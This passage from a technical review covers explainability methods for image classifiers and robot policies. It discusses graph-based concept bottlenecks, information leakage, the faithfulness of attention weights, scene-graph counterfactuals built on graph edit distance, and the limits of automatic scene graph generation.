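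The attention weights contain even less information about pairs than one might expect. In each of the network's parallel units, or heads, the weight that node $v$ gives to node $u$ increases with

$$e_{vu}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(p_v+q_u),$$

where $p_v$ is a number computed from the receiving node and $q_u$ a number computed from the sending node. LeakyReLU is a function that always increases. The node with the largest $q_u$ therefore gets the most attention from every node. If "person" draws most on "field" in some head, so does "horse". G-CBM averages four or six heads, so the final ranking can differ between nodes, but each head has only a single ranking of concepts.

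Hossain and colleagues did not test the effect of removing links. Their closest experiment replaced the graph attention network with a plain network, which lowered the AUC on all four datasets by 0.006 to 0.067. But this replacement also changes how the model transforms each node, so the drop can't be attributed to the links alone. Retraining the graph attention network with each node connected only to itself would be more informative. Another version could keep all the links but give them equal weight.

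Other graph-based bottlenecks also learn their links. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), an edge is the learned strength of association between two concepts. Such associations are useful for interventions. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of earrings and necklaces, which people often wear together. If a user corrects the score for earrings upward, the model also raises its estimate for a necklace. This association is based on co-occurrence, so it would be the same however the objects were arranged.

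### Concepts that take several objects

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a concept apply to more than one object. "Cup" still takes one object, but "on" takes two, in a fixed order, so on(cup, table) and on(table, cup) have separate scores. The rules have the form

$$\forall v\;\exists u:\ \varphi\bigl(b(v,u)\bigr)\rightarrow p(v).$$

Here $v$ is the object whose label the model predicts, $u$ stands for any other objects involved, $b$ is the list of concepts the rule may use, called a template, and $\varphi$ combines these concepts. The person who builds the model writes the template. The model learns to score the concepts, and in one version it also learns $\varphi$ as a logical rule.

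As an invented example, suppose the rule is that $v$ is a cup, $u$ is a table, and $v$ is on $u$. A picture shows one cup and two tables. For each table, the model takes the lowest of the three scores for "and". It then takes the higher of the two results for "there exists".

| Table tried as $u$ | cup($v$) | table($u$) | on($v$, $u$) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left table | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
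| Right table | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The prediction is 0.80, and the explanation identifies the right table as the reason. A rule for "two wheels" is also possible, but it needs a condition such as "$u_1$ is left of $u_2$", because otherwise both variables could stand for the same wheel.

Barbiero and colleagues ran two experiments with images. In one, the model predicted whether a player wins, loses or draws at rock-paper-scissors, using 200 pairs of photographs of hands. In the other, it predicted from drawings of discs from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle whether each disc was in a proper place, with a larger disc below it and a smaller one above.

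The rule-learning version reached an AUC of 0.99 on the hands and 1.00 on the discs, while ordinary bottlenecks scored between 0.51 and 0.64. For example, when a player showed paper, an ordinary bottleneck using only that hand gave 0.31 for a win, 0.32 for a draw and 0.36 for a loss. A relational model that also scored the other hand as scissors gave 1.00 for a loss. This shows the limitation of ordinary bottlenecks clearly, but it isn't a fair comparison of the models, because nobody can tell who won from one hand.

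The tower is a better test of spatial relations because its concepts include "directly on top of" and "larger than". Models trained on towers of three discs still had an AUC of about 0.85 on towers of seven. With only five labelled examples of each concept, the rule-learning version reached 0.91 on the discs and 0.98 on the hands. To test interventions, Barbiero and colleagues added enough noise to make about half of the concept scores wrong, which reduced performance to chance. Correcting the concepts and rules brought the rule-learning version back to 1.00 on both tasks, while ordinary bottlenecks stayed at 0.60 or below even with correct concepts.

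The classifier predicted well, but not all of its rules made sense. Barbiero and colleagues print two rules for the tower. One matches the definition of a proper place. The other requires two discs each to be on top of the other and two discs each to be larger than the other, which is impossible in any tower.

Both experiments also supplied the objects as separate images, so the model never had to find them in a photograph. A crowded scene would be much harder, because with 20 objects and two extra variables in a rule, the model has to try 400 combinations for each object it labels. Barbiero and colleagues list scaling and the need for templates written by hand as the main limits of their method.

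### A scene graph between a camera and a robot

*SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. A robot policy is a model that chooses movements from camera images and an instruction such as "close the drawer". SIR turns the image into a graph of objects. Each node holds a cropped picture of an object and the coordinates of its box, and each edge holds the distance between two objects. One module scores the nodes and keeps only the few with the highest scores. A graph network then summarises these for the policy, which gets no other view of the scene.

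Mattes and colleagues tested SIR on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with and without three to nine extra objects that the policy had not seen in training.

| Input to the policy | Success, usual scene (%) | Success, extra objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Graph of all objects | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Selected objects, no guidance on relevance | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Selected objects, with guidance (SIR) | 19.5 | 19.2 |

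With the extra objects, the image policy lost about a fifth of its successes and SIR lost almost none. The graph of all objects was nearly as stable as SIR, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from dividing the scene into objects. SIR also had help from an extra term in the training objective, which rewarded it for choosing objects relevant to the instruction.

The main reservation is that the simulator supplied perfect outlines of every object. When Mattes and colleagues used a detector's outlines instead, policies with the full graph succeeded about 12.5% of the time, less often than the image policy in the usual scene. They had not retrained the policies on the detector's outlines, which may explain part of the drop. On a second set of tasks, the image policy completed 1.5 tasks out of five, slightly more than the best graph policy's 1.4.

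There is little evidence that the spatial links helped. In one comparison, a full graph with cropped pictures but no coordinates or distances succeeded 16.7% of the time, and a version with coordinates and distances succeeded 15.9% of the time. The second version also used a smaller image encoder, which may have lowered its success rate.

The selected objects exposed a problem with the training data. When the task was to close a single door, SIR kept almost nothing but the robot's base and gripper. It nearly always dropped the cabinet and the microwave, even though the door belonged to one of them, and still succeeded 65.5% of the time. Mattes and colleagues infer that the doors' positions vary so little that a fixed movement is often enough. They also made a Grad-CAM map of the image policy for a drawer task, but its highlighted area moved over nearly the whole picture during the attempt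 and did not help find such faults.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

SIR removes the unselected nodes before the graph network runs, so their features can't reach the policy through the graph. But a box around the robot's arm also contains whatever is behind the arm, which may include the door. The list of selected objects would then leave out an object that can still affect the policy.

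The same problem affects concept scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team. Formally, a concept leaks if its score contains more information about the label, or about another concept, than the concept's true value does.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between training images, so that the labels no longer describe the images. A model that predicts only from the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The latent-class model, which links its yes-or-no concepts, scored 1%, so links between concepts don't have to cause leakage. Another model with yes-or-no concepts also scored 1%. A model with continuous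 concept activations scored 65%, about the same as with the correct labels, so rich concept representations can cause leakage.

Links don't necessarily prevent leakage either. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a bottleneck in which the user decides which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each class. They tested it on pictures of clothing with concepts too coarse to separate all the classes, such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Perfect concept scores would allow at most 60% accuracy, so anything above that had to come from leakage.

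An ordinary bottleneck reached 91% accuracy. Restricting only the links between concepts still gave 90%, or 68% when the model also treated some concepts as mutually exclusive. Restricting the links from concepts to classes lowered accuracy to 57%, with no measurable leakage, probably because the score for "shoes", for example, could no longer convey information about pullovers. The test only detects leakage that lifts accuracy above the ceiling, so smaller amounts could remain.

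G-CBM is likely to leak because its nodes hold long lists of numbers, every node can influence every class, and nothing forces a node to encode only its own concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found in synthetic experiments that the size of the concept representation strongly affects leakage. Hossain and colleagues report no leakage test, and the usual ones need concept labels, which G-CBM doesn't have. One could instead test for leakage by replacing each node's features with its concept's fixed pattern, multiplied by how much of the pattern the image contains. If accuracy then fell sharply, the model must have been using details that the concept's name doesn't cover.

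The rule-learning model of Barbiero and colleagues has a narrower gap. Its rules use only concept scores, but the network selects which rule to apply from richer internal representations of the concepts, so the choice of rule could carry information that the scores don't contain.

Low leakage scores can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four kinds of bottleneck, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A leakage score is therefore useful only with an intervention test of whether changing the concepts changes the prediction.

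*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a leaky model that had learned to respond to interventions reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model with little leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species.

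This is a good argument for using such models when accuracy and the ability to correct mistakes matter most. It is weaker when the goal is to find out whether a model uses relations. A model could pick up the relation "cup on table" through the leak while its explanation lists only "cup" and "table", and the reader would wrongly conclude that the arrangement made no difference.

### Attention weights and explanations

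A high attention weight means that one node contributes a large share to another's average, but later layers may not use that contribution, so the prediction doesn't necessarily depend on it. Espinosa Zarlenga cites several studies showing that attention weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect how a model reaches its decision. Hossain and colleagues avoid part of this problem by ranking concepts with gradients instead of attention, but that ranking covers only the nodes.

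*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) tests attention by weakening it on one link at a time and comparing the change in output with the importance an explanation gave that link. A graph with ten concepts has 90 links between different nodes, counting both directions, so this test would take little computation for G-CBM.

Training can also make attention more informative. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compared ways of explaining models that coordinate groups of agents. It found that explanations based on attention were the most faithful when the model had been trained to concentrate its attention on fewer links. It is unknown whether this also holds for concept graphs.

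### Explaining a replacement instead of the original

A graph-based bottleneck explains only its own predictions. If a hospital already uses a ResNet-50 to screen for melanoma, building G-CBM on the same network doesn't explain the existing system's mistakes. G-CBM processes separate patches instead of the whole picture and has a newly trained final part, so the two systems can give different predictions for the same patient.

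The hospital could switch to G-CBM, which makes sense if the new model is at least as accurate as the old one. In the published results, it was for ResNet-50 but not for MobileNet-V2. The hospital could also train the graph model to imitate the old one, but the graph model would then be a surrogate, with the same weakness as CoReX's rules. With a closed vision-language model, outsiders can't build on the internal features.

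These methods are therefore naturally suited to building new classifiers. Of the three main designs, only the relational bottleneck includes named relations such as "on" in its predictions, and its image experiments used objects that were already separated. Applying it to ordinary photographs would require software that finds the objects and scores the relations between them. Scene-graph generators do this, but any relation they miss or wrongly add would cause an error in the classifier's reasoning.

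## Scene graphs and the smallest graph edit that changes the class

Scene graphs can also help explain a classifier that already exists, even a closed one. The method of Dimitriou and colleagues needs a collection of photographs with scene graphs and works in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on every photograph and record its labels.
2. Take the photograph to be explained. Among the photographs with a different label, find the one whose scene graph takes the least editing to reach.
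3. Show the second photograph together with the list of edits, such as "add (helmet, on, head)".

If the true classes are known, the second photograph comes from the class that the classifier most often confuses with the first photograph's class. Otherwise, it can have any label that differs from the first photograph's.

### What an edit costs

Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one object or one relation. The graph edit distance between two graphs $G$ and $H$ is the cost of the cheapest series of edits that turns $G$ into $H$:

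$$\mathrm{GED}(G,H)=\min_{e_1,\dots,e_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}c(e_i),$$

where $c(e_i)$ is the cost of edit $e_i$. The costs come from WordNet, a database of English that places specific concepts under more general ones. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Choose your Data Wisely*, introduced this way of setting costs with a small example. "Cat" and "dog" sit under "mammal", "ant" sits under "insect", and both groups sit under "animal". Replacing a cat with a dog takes one step up and one step down, so it costs 2. Replacing it with an ant costs 4. Inserting or deleting a concept costs the number of steps to the top of the hierarchy. Users can also give an edit an infinite cost if it makes no sense, such as turning an old person into a young one.

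In an invented example, a photograph labelled "riding" has the triples (person, on, horse) and (horse, in, field). Replacing "on" with "beside" adds 2 to the edit distance, as does replacing "horse" with "donkey". Replacing "field" with "street" adds 5, and replacing "horse" with "bicycle" adds 8.

| Photograph | Label | Triples | Edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grooming | (person, beside, horse), (horse, in, field) | on → beside | 2 |
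| 2 | Farm visit | (person, beside, donkey), (donkey, in, field) | on → beside, horse → donkey | 4 |
| 3 | Cycling | (person, on, bicycle), (bicycle, in, street) | horse → bicycle, field → street | 13 |

Photograph 1 is the nearest, so the explanation is the single edit "on → beside". If the collection didn't include photograph 1, the explanation would use photograph 2 and also list the donkey, even though the classifier would be the same.

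### Replacing the distance with a graph network

Calculating the exact distance between two graphs requires finding the best way to pair up their objects. Two graphs with 15 objects each have about 1.3 trillion possible pairings, even without insertions and deletions. Dimitriou and colleagues therefore use a faster algorithm that finds a good pairing but not always the best one. A collection of 500 photographs still has about 125,000 pairs, so they train a graph network to estimate the distances.

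The network turns each graph into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that the squared distance between two lists comes close to the edit distance between the graphs. Let $u_i$ be the numbers that describe object $i$, which start from the object's name, and let $\mathcal N(i)$ be the objects linked to it. The published formula for a graph with $n$ objects is

$$h_G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(u_i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}u_j\Bigr).$$

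The links determine which objects are neighbours, but the relation words on them don't appear in the formula. The network would give the same list of numbers to a person on a horse, a person beside a horse and a person behind a horse, so it can't be used to find which of these relations is closest to the one in the original photograph. The relation words matter only at the end, when the software computes the edit distance to the retrieved photograph and lists the edits.

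The network is also inaccurate. It ranked the photograph with the smallest edit distance first for 19% of bird photographs, and for 25% and 21% of photographs in two sets from Visual Genome. It ranked that photograph in the top four 42 to 49% of the time.

The network also didn't save much time. For one of the Visual Genome sets, computing all the distances directly took 3.9 hours, and training the network took 3.3. Training probably took that long because the network learned from the distances of more than half of the pairs. At the speed of the direct computation, comparing one photograph with the 499 others would take about a minute, so someone who wants to explain only a few predictions can skip the network and avoid its errors.

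Networks that learn from the graphs alone don't need edit distances. In *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024), the best of these networks found the nearest graph only 11% of the time, compared with 25% for the supervised network on the same set. *SCENIR* (Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) trained an improved version on 11,000 graphs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Its first choice scored 31 out of 100 for agreement with the edit-distance ranking, compared with 16 for CLIP. These networks make larger collections practical, but their first choice will often still not be the nearest photograph.

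### What a set of concepts leaves out

The earlier method of Dervakos and colleagues, from the same group in Athens, avoids most of the computation needed to compare graphs by turning each graph into a set. It adds each link to the object where the link starts, so a cat eating a fish in water becomes {cat, eating a fish}, {fish, in water} and {water}.

Folding loses information when a picture contains two objects of the same kind. Dimitriou and colleagues give the example of a person on a motorbike inside a shop, with a second motorbike on the road outside. The set records a person riding a motorbike, a motorbike in a shop and a motorbike on a road, but not which motorbike the person is on, so the person could be a customer trying out a motorbike or a driver in traffic.

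The published comparisons don't measure this loss. For birds and Visual Genome, the set method used only the names of the concepts, without their links. Without links, the riding photograph and photograph 1 in the example above are identical, so the list of edits would be empty. The results show how graphs compare with bare lists of concepts, but not how much they improve on folded links.

### Results on birds

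Dimitriou and colleagues compared their method with the set method and with a 2022 method that swaps regions between two photographs and needs access to the network's internals. The last column below gives the average number of nodes and edges per graph.

| Pictures | Method | Node edits | Edge edits | All edits | Size of a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | Region swaps | 8.43 | 4.70 | 13.13 | 56.0 |
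| CUB birds | Sets | 8.07 | 3.66 | 11.73 | 56.0 |
| CUB birds | Graphs | 6.16 | 4.34 | 10.50 | 56.0 |
| Visual Genome, dense graphs | Sets | 4.91 | 7.29 | 12.20 | 16.3 |
| Visual Genome, dense graphs | Graphs | 4.95 | 7.15 | 12.11 | 16.3 |
| Visual Genome, random sample | Sets | 12.15 | 7.52 | 19.67 | 23.3 |
| Visual Genome, random sample | Graphs | 12.18 | 7.54 | 19.72 | 23.3 |

On birds, the graph method needed the fewest edits overall. Compared with the set method, it needed fewer node edits but more edge edits (4.34 versus 3.66).

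CUB has no scene graphs, so Dimitriou and colleagues built them from its annotations, linking each bird to its parts and each part to attributes such as colour and shape. On average, a graph has 28.52 nodes and 27.52 edges. Connecting all the nodes in a graph takes at least one edge fewer than the number of nodes, so these graphs are trees. They can show that a beak is yellow and a wing is brown, whereas a list of concepts might not show which colour belongs to which part. But they don't include relations between objects, such as "on" or "beside".

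The number of edits also favours the graph method, because the software counts edits with the same distance that this method, unlike the region-swap method, is designed to minimise. The ranking scores have the same problem, because they measure how closely each method reproduces the order given by edit distance.

Human judgments avoid this circularity. Dimitriou and colleagues recruited 33 engineering students who knew nothing about bird species and showed them a bird with two counterfactual photographs. The students preferred the graph method's photograph 49% of the time and the set method's 19%, and were undecided 32% of the time. The percentages and the published p-value of 0.003 correspond to 88 judgments, of which 43 favoured graphs and 17 favoured sets. The students also preferred the graph method to region swaps, by 48% to 26%.

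The preferences are clear, but the p-value is probably too low, because each student could judge several pairs and the test appears to treat all judgments as independent. The students also judged photographs rather than explanations of a classifier. In the original survey, which this one extended, Dervakos and colleagues asked which photograph showed a bird semantically closer to the first. A method that retrieves more similar birds should win that comparison regardless of what the classifier uses.

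In a second experiment, the students learned to tell two species apart with the names hidden. They studied example pairs with the edits marked in colour on the graphs, then classified new photographs. The 17 students who studied both photographs and graphs were right 93.9% of the time. The 16 who studied only the graphs were right 89.3% of the time, even though they had to match words such as "cone-shaped beak" to real birds themselves. Participants trained with region swaps were right 82.1% of the time, but that was in the 2022 study, which had different participants and blurred most of each training picture.

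The experiment is good evidence that people can learn from graph edits, but weaker evidence that they learned about the classifier, because knowing a bird's species is enough to predict the classifier's output whenever it is correct, and the attributes in the graphs came from human annotators. Dimitriou and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with everyday scenes because people already know how a kitchen differs from a bedroom. They add that if a classifier relied on televisions to recognise bedrooms, people would ignore the televisions and use common sense. But an explanation should help people predict the classifier's mistakes in such a case.

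### Results on everyday scenes

Visual Genome is the better test of relations because its edges link objects to each other. On its photographs, the graph method's advantage over sets nearly disappears. It needed 0.09 fewer edits on the dense graphs and 0.05 more on the random sample. The two methods chose the same photograph in 75% of the dense cases and 73% of the random ones.

When the two methods disagreed, the graph method needed fewer edits on average on the dense graphs (12.03 against 12.38) but more on the random sample (19.89 against 19.44). Its total edit cost was 5% lower on the dense graphs and 3% lower on the random sample. Relations therefore seem to help a little when the graphs contain many of them. The gain may be small partly because the network's formula leaves out the relation words.

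Some individual examples are more persuasive. For a photograph of a surfer riding a board, the graph method retrieved a closer match, another man on a board, while the set method retrieved a man holding one. But the classifier in this experiment predicts types of place, such as a kitchen or a beach, so whether a man is on his board or holding it may hardly affect its score. A better match also keeps the relation the same, so the relation doesn't appear in the list of edits.

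A larger problem is that even the "smallest" edits are large relative to the graphs. A dense graph has about 16 nodes and edges, and reaching its nearest counterfactual takes 12 edits. In the random sample, graphs with 23 nodes and edges take about 20 edits. The original photograph and its counterfactual have little in common, so the reader can't tell which difference changed the label. Any of the 4,095 combinations of one or more of the 12 edits could have been enough to change it. A larger collection would contain closer matches, but each added photograph would also need a graph.

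### What the classifier contributes to the explanation

The explanation uses no information about the classifier except its labels for the photographs in the collection. Two classifiers that reach the same labels for different reasons therefore get the same explanations, as they do with the rules of CoReX.

Dervakos and colleagues admit that they don't know how a classifier would label an image after the proposed edits. In their example, a classifier labels a photograph of an animal in a forest "wild animal", and the proposed edit replaces the forest with a bedroom. They knew the label of a second photograph, which shows a bedroom, but had no way to edit the pixels of the first and run the classifier again.

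Dervakos and colleagues collected 190 web photographs of people riding bicycles or motorbikes and 69 of people with parked ones, then sorted them by hand into "driver" and "pedestrian". Both classes contain people and vehicles, so a list of objects can't easily separate them. Dimitriou and colleagues reused the photographs and labels, so the "classifier" in their experiment was the people who had sorted the photographs.

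The method can find a relation that separates two classes. For example, the most common edits for turning a pedestrian into a driver included adding (man, on, bike) and (helmet, on, head), and deleting (seat, on, bike), since a rider covers the seat. Edits to single objects made less sense. Adding wheels, for instance, does not separate the classes, because parked bikes have wheels too.

The researchers, however, sorted the photographs by whether the person was riding, so a cyclist without a helmet would still be a driver. The helmet is on the list because riders often wear one. If a neural network had assigned the labels, the list would not show whether the network used the person's position, the helmet or the covered seat.

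Dervakos and colleagues combine many explanations by giving each concept or relation a score, which is the number of times the edits introduce it, minus the number of times they remove it, divided by the number of explanations. If the edits in 100 explanations add "riding" 60 times and remove it 5 times, its score is 0.55. Combining explanations this way largely cancels out random differences between photographs, but anything that regularly accompanies riding, such as a helmet, also gets a high score.

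An easy control would be to also retrieve the nearest photograph with the *same* label and score the edits needed to reach it in the same way. Edits that are equally common in both lists have little to do with the label. This control would remove ordinary variation between photographs, but not the helmet.

The main argument for the method is still that it needs only the classifier's labels. It also uses real photographs, so the classifier never has to handle an unnatural masked or pasted picture. The method can reveal mistakes worth investigating. Dervakos and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactual to one bedroom was another bedroom with a child in it, which the classifier had labelled "playhouse". It had labelled another bedroom, with a cat in it, "veterinarian's office". Running the classifier on more bedrooms with children or cats would test whether their presence causes these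 errors.

Dervakos and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that detects COVID-19 from recordings of coughs. The edits often changed the person's sex, so the researchers checked the training data and found that 42% of the women had tested positive, compared with 27% of the men. The edits led them to a plausible source of bias, but the evidence for it came from the training data.

Members of the same group have since criticised both methods for assuming, without providing evidence, that classifiers understand scenes as people do (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025). Their own method, *V-CECE*, uses an image generator to apply the proposed edits to the photograph one at a time, and runs the classifier after each edit until the label changes.

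In one example from *V-CECE*, a classifier decides from a street scene whether a car should stop or go. The first proposed edit removes the car blocking the road. Spanos and colleagues report that a vision-language model's output changed at the same point as people's answers, while a convolutional network's output stayed "stop" until many edits had heavily altered the picture. The damage from those edits may itself have changed the network's output. The example still shows that an edit people find decisive can leave the label unchanged. *V-CECE* leaves out the links between objects, so it can't test an edit such as changing "on" to "beside".

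### Scene graphs made by software

Few photographs come with a scene graph, and human annotators leave things out. Dervakos and colleagues describe the relations in Visual Genome as few and inconsistent, since a relation may be recorded in one photograph but not in a similar one. The method treats a missing relation as a real difference between the photographs, so the explanation includes it as an edit.

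Software can produce a graph for any photograph, but it has few examples of most relations to learn from. The standard benchmark is a version of Visual Genome with 150 kinds of object and 50 relations. According to *SGG-R3* (2026), the 15 most common relations account for 94.6% of the examples, and the 20 rarest for 1.45%.

Researchers therefore report two scores. Recall is the share of annotated triples that a scene graph generator finds within a fixed number of guesses, usually 50 or 100. Mean recall is the average of the recall for each relation, so "eating" counts as much as "on". A generator that found every example of the 15 most common relations and nothing else would have a recall of about 95% and a mean recall of 30%. *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a trade-off in which favouring rare relations in training raises mean recall but lowers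 recall.

Relations missing from the training data are even harder to detect. *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (2026) withheld 15 relations from training and tested a generator on them. The generator found 31% of the examples of "riding", 25% of "says" and 13% of "eating". Three of the withheld relations, "on", "of" and "in", made up 92.4% of the examples, so overall recall mostly measures performance on those three. Generators trained on "riding" should do better on it.

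Recent gains on rare relations have been modest. *CAGE-SGG* (2026), which checks whether each predicted relation depends on evidence in the picture, improved mean recall by 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points over two strong earlier generators. *ZeroRel* also targets rare relations, by adding outside common-sense knowledge.

High recall on common relations can also be misleading, because the objects' names are often enough to guess the relation, as Zellers and colleagues found. A generator that relies on the names will produce (person, on, horse) for a groom standing beside a horse. The groom's photograph then has the same graph as the rider's, so no edit is left to explain their different labels. An explanation such as "on → beside" requires the correct relation in both photographs. If the generator is right 70% of the time, independently for each photograph, it will get both right only about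 half the time.

Many generators also add too many relations. Milewski, Moens and Trusca (2026), in *Human-like scene graph generation and evaluation*, attribute this to the emphasis on recall and argue that it makes the graphs poorly suited to human inspection. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) shows an example in which R1-SGG, a vision-language model, repeated similar spatial relations between objects and parts of the background.

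Extra links especially distort edit distance. If a generator links every pair of ten objects with "near", it adds 45 links. Removing one unimportant background object then deletes nine of them, which can easily add more to the distance than replacing "on" with "beside". The nearest graph may therefore be the one with the most similar unimportant objects and links.

More selective generators reduce this problem. Milewski and colleagues train theirs with captions, assuming that people mention what matters in a picture, and report that this brought its graphs closer to human-made ones, as measured by edit distance. *SceneGraphVLM* produces graphs closer in size to human ones but still misses some small objects and secondary relations.

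Dimitriou and colleagues tried two sources of graphs for the driver photographs. A scene-graph generator gave an average of 9.4 relations per photograph, and a program that extracted relations from automatic captions gave 1.8. Overall, both led to broadly similar edits, so poor graphs may be good enough for summaries over hundreds of photographs. Errors matter more when explaining one photograph, because a single wrong link can change both the retrieved photograph and the list of edits.

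### Ranked relations for explaining robot failures

Long lists of relations were already a problem in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021), an early study of scene-graph explanations for ordinary users. In the study, a robot fails to pick up an object, such as a credit card under a newspaper, and the explanation should help a person find the cause and fix it.

Das and Chernova adapted the scene-graph network of Zellers and colleagues and trained it on simulated pictures of cluttered rooms, each with about 13 objects and 30 spatial relations. The simplest explanation listed every relation that involved the object. A second version used classifiers to compare the relations in pairs and kept only those that best explained the failure. The classifiers learned from examples in which people who knew about the failure had marked the better explanation.

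In the main experiment, 90 people each judged 16 failures without help and then 16 others in one of six conditions, including one with no explanation. Ranked explanations improved participants' ability to identify the cause more than unranked ones, a vaguer earlier type such as "the credit card is occluded", or no explanation. Das and Chernova found this with both hand-made graphs and graphs from the network.

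The network's errors mattered more for harder failures. When several objects were in the way at once, only ranked explanations from hand-made graphs clearly helped people identify the causes. The network predicted 84.9% of relations correctly, but it received the true outlines and names of all the objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

A scene graph suits this task because the cause is in the scene. The newspaper prevents the robot from reaching the card, whatever the robot's software computes. For an image classifier, a similar ranking could shorten a list of 12 edits to the one or two that matter, but it would need examples where researchers know which change affected the label. They can get these by changing one relation in a photograph and running the classifier again.

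## Editing an image so that only a relation changes

Editing a photograph so that the person stands beside the horse, then running the classifier again, is the most direct test of whether the "riding" score depends on the person being on the horse. Unlike masking or retrieving a second photograph, this edit keeps the same person, horse and field, so any change in the score comes from the new arrangement or from the editing itself.

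### The relation effect

Editing can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the relation. The software has to fill the hole the rider leaves, and it may blur an edge or change the light. A second edit measures this damage. Let $x^-$ be the photograph after a relation-breaking edit, which changes one relation and keeps the objects and the background. Let $x^0$ be the photograph after a relation-preserving edit, a comparable change that leaves the relation intact. The relation effect is

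$$R=f(x^0)-f(x^-),$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the label.

Suppose the original photograph scores 0.90 for "riding". Sliding the rider slightly forward along the horse's back keeps the relation but lowers the score to 0.84, so this 0.06 drop comes from the editing itself. Putting the rider on the ground instead removes the relation and lowers the score to 0.41. The effect of the relation is therefore $0.84-0.41=0.43$. The full drop from the original, 0.49, would overstate it by including the effect of editing.

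Editing accounts for 12% of the total drop in probability but 21% of the drop in log-odds, where the three scores are 2.20, 1.66 and −0.36. Log-odds are safer when the original score is close to 1, because serious damage then barely changes the probability.

The result also depends on the control. Sliding the rider forward leaves a smaller hole than moving the rider to the ground, so it may understate the damage from editing. It also keeps the rider in the upper half of the picture, so a classifier that only detects a person there would show a large effect without using the relation. Moving the rider and horse down together would reveal this, because it changes their positions but keeps the relation. Using several controls also shows how much the score varies for irrelevant reasons. If the score ranges from 0.75 to 0.88 across edits that preserve the relation, a drop to 0.41 is clear evidence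 that the relation matters, but a drop to 0.72 could be ordinary variation.

Testing a closed model that returns only labels takes more photographs. If the model still returns "riding" for 92 of 100 photographs after the edit that preserves the relation, and for 35 after the edit that breaks it, the relation's effect on the label is 57 percentage points.

The relation effect equals the drop in the joint part of the score, which was 2.5 in the earlier example, if editing does no damage and the move doesn't change the score of the person alone or the horse alone.

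### Region swaps replace parts and keep the arrangement

The first counterfactual edits for image classifiers, by Goyal and colleagues, aimed instead to turn one label into another with the fewest changes. Their method works on the network's feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell describes one area of the picture. At each step, it replaces one cell of the first picture's grid with a cell from a second picture that has the target label, choosing the swap that most raises the target label's score. It repeats this until the label changes. With two 7 by 7 grids, there are 2,401 possible swaps at each step.

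Any cell can replace any other, so the method may put a head where a wing was. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, discouraged this by using a second network to estimate whether two cells show the same part. They also drew cells from several pictures, which gave the method more choice. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, went further by outlining the bird or dog with SAM and allowing swaps only inside the outline. They compared the three methods on bird photographs classified by a ResNet-50:

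| Method | Swaps needed | Both cells contain a labelled body part (%) | Both cells contain the same part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 3.5 | 50.9 | 6.8 |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 3.2 | 60.3 | 30.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.0 | 61.9 | 29.1 |

These improvements make the explanations easier to read but less suitable for relations. Replacing a beak with another beak keeps the arrangement of the parts fixed by design. Restricting swaps to the object's outline rules out changes to the surroundings or to a second object. Moving a rider from on top of a horse to beside it would take at least two coordinated swaps, one to remove the person above the horse and one to add a person beside it. The search picks one swap at a time by its effect on the score, so it does not look for swaps that work together. Even if it made both swaps, the output would be a set of highlighted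 cells that someone would still have to interpret as a change from "on" to "beside".

### Diffusion models and concept edits

Newer methods generate a complete new picture with a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. The usual procedure adds noise to the photograph until some detail disappears, then removes it while steering the result towards the target label. The aim is to minimise

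$$\lambda\,L(f(x'),y')+D(x',x),$$

where $x'$ is the new picture, $y'$ is the target label, $L$ is large when the model's output is far from that label, $D$ is the distance from the original picture, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

This formula doesn't limit the change to one relation. The easiest way to remove the label "riding" may be to turn the horse into a cow or blur the saddle. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) criticise earlier methods for spreading entangled changes across the picture, and allow changes only inside a region chosen beforehand. A region covering the rider and the empty ground beside the horse would leave enough room to show the rider standing beside the horse, but the generator could also remove the rider or change their clothes.

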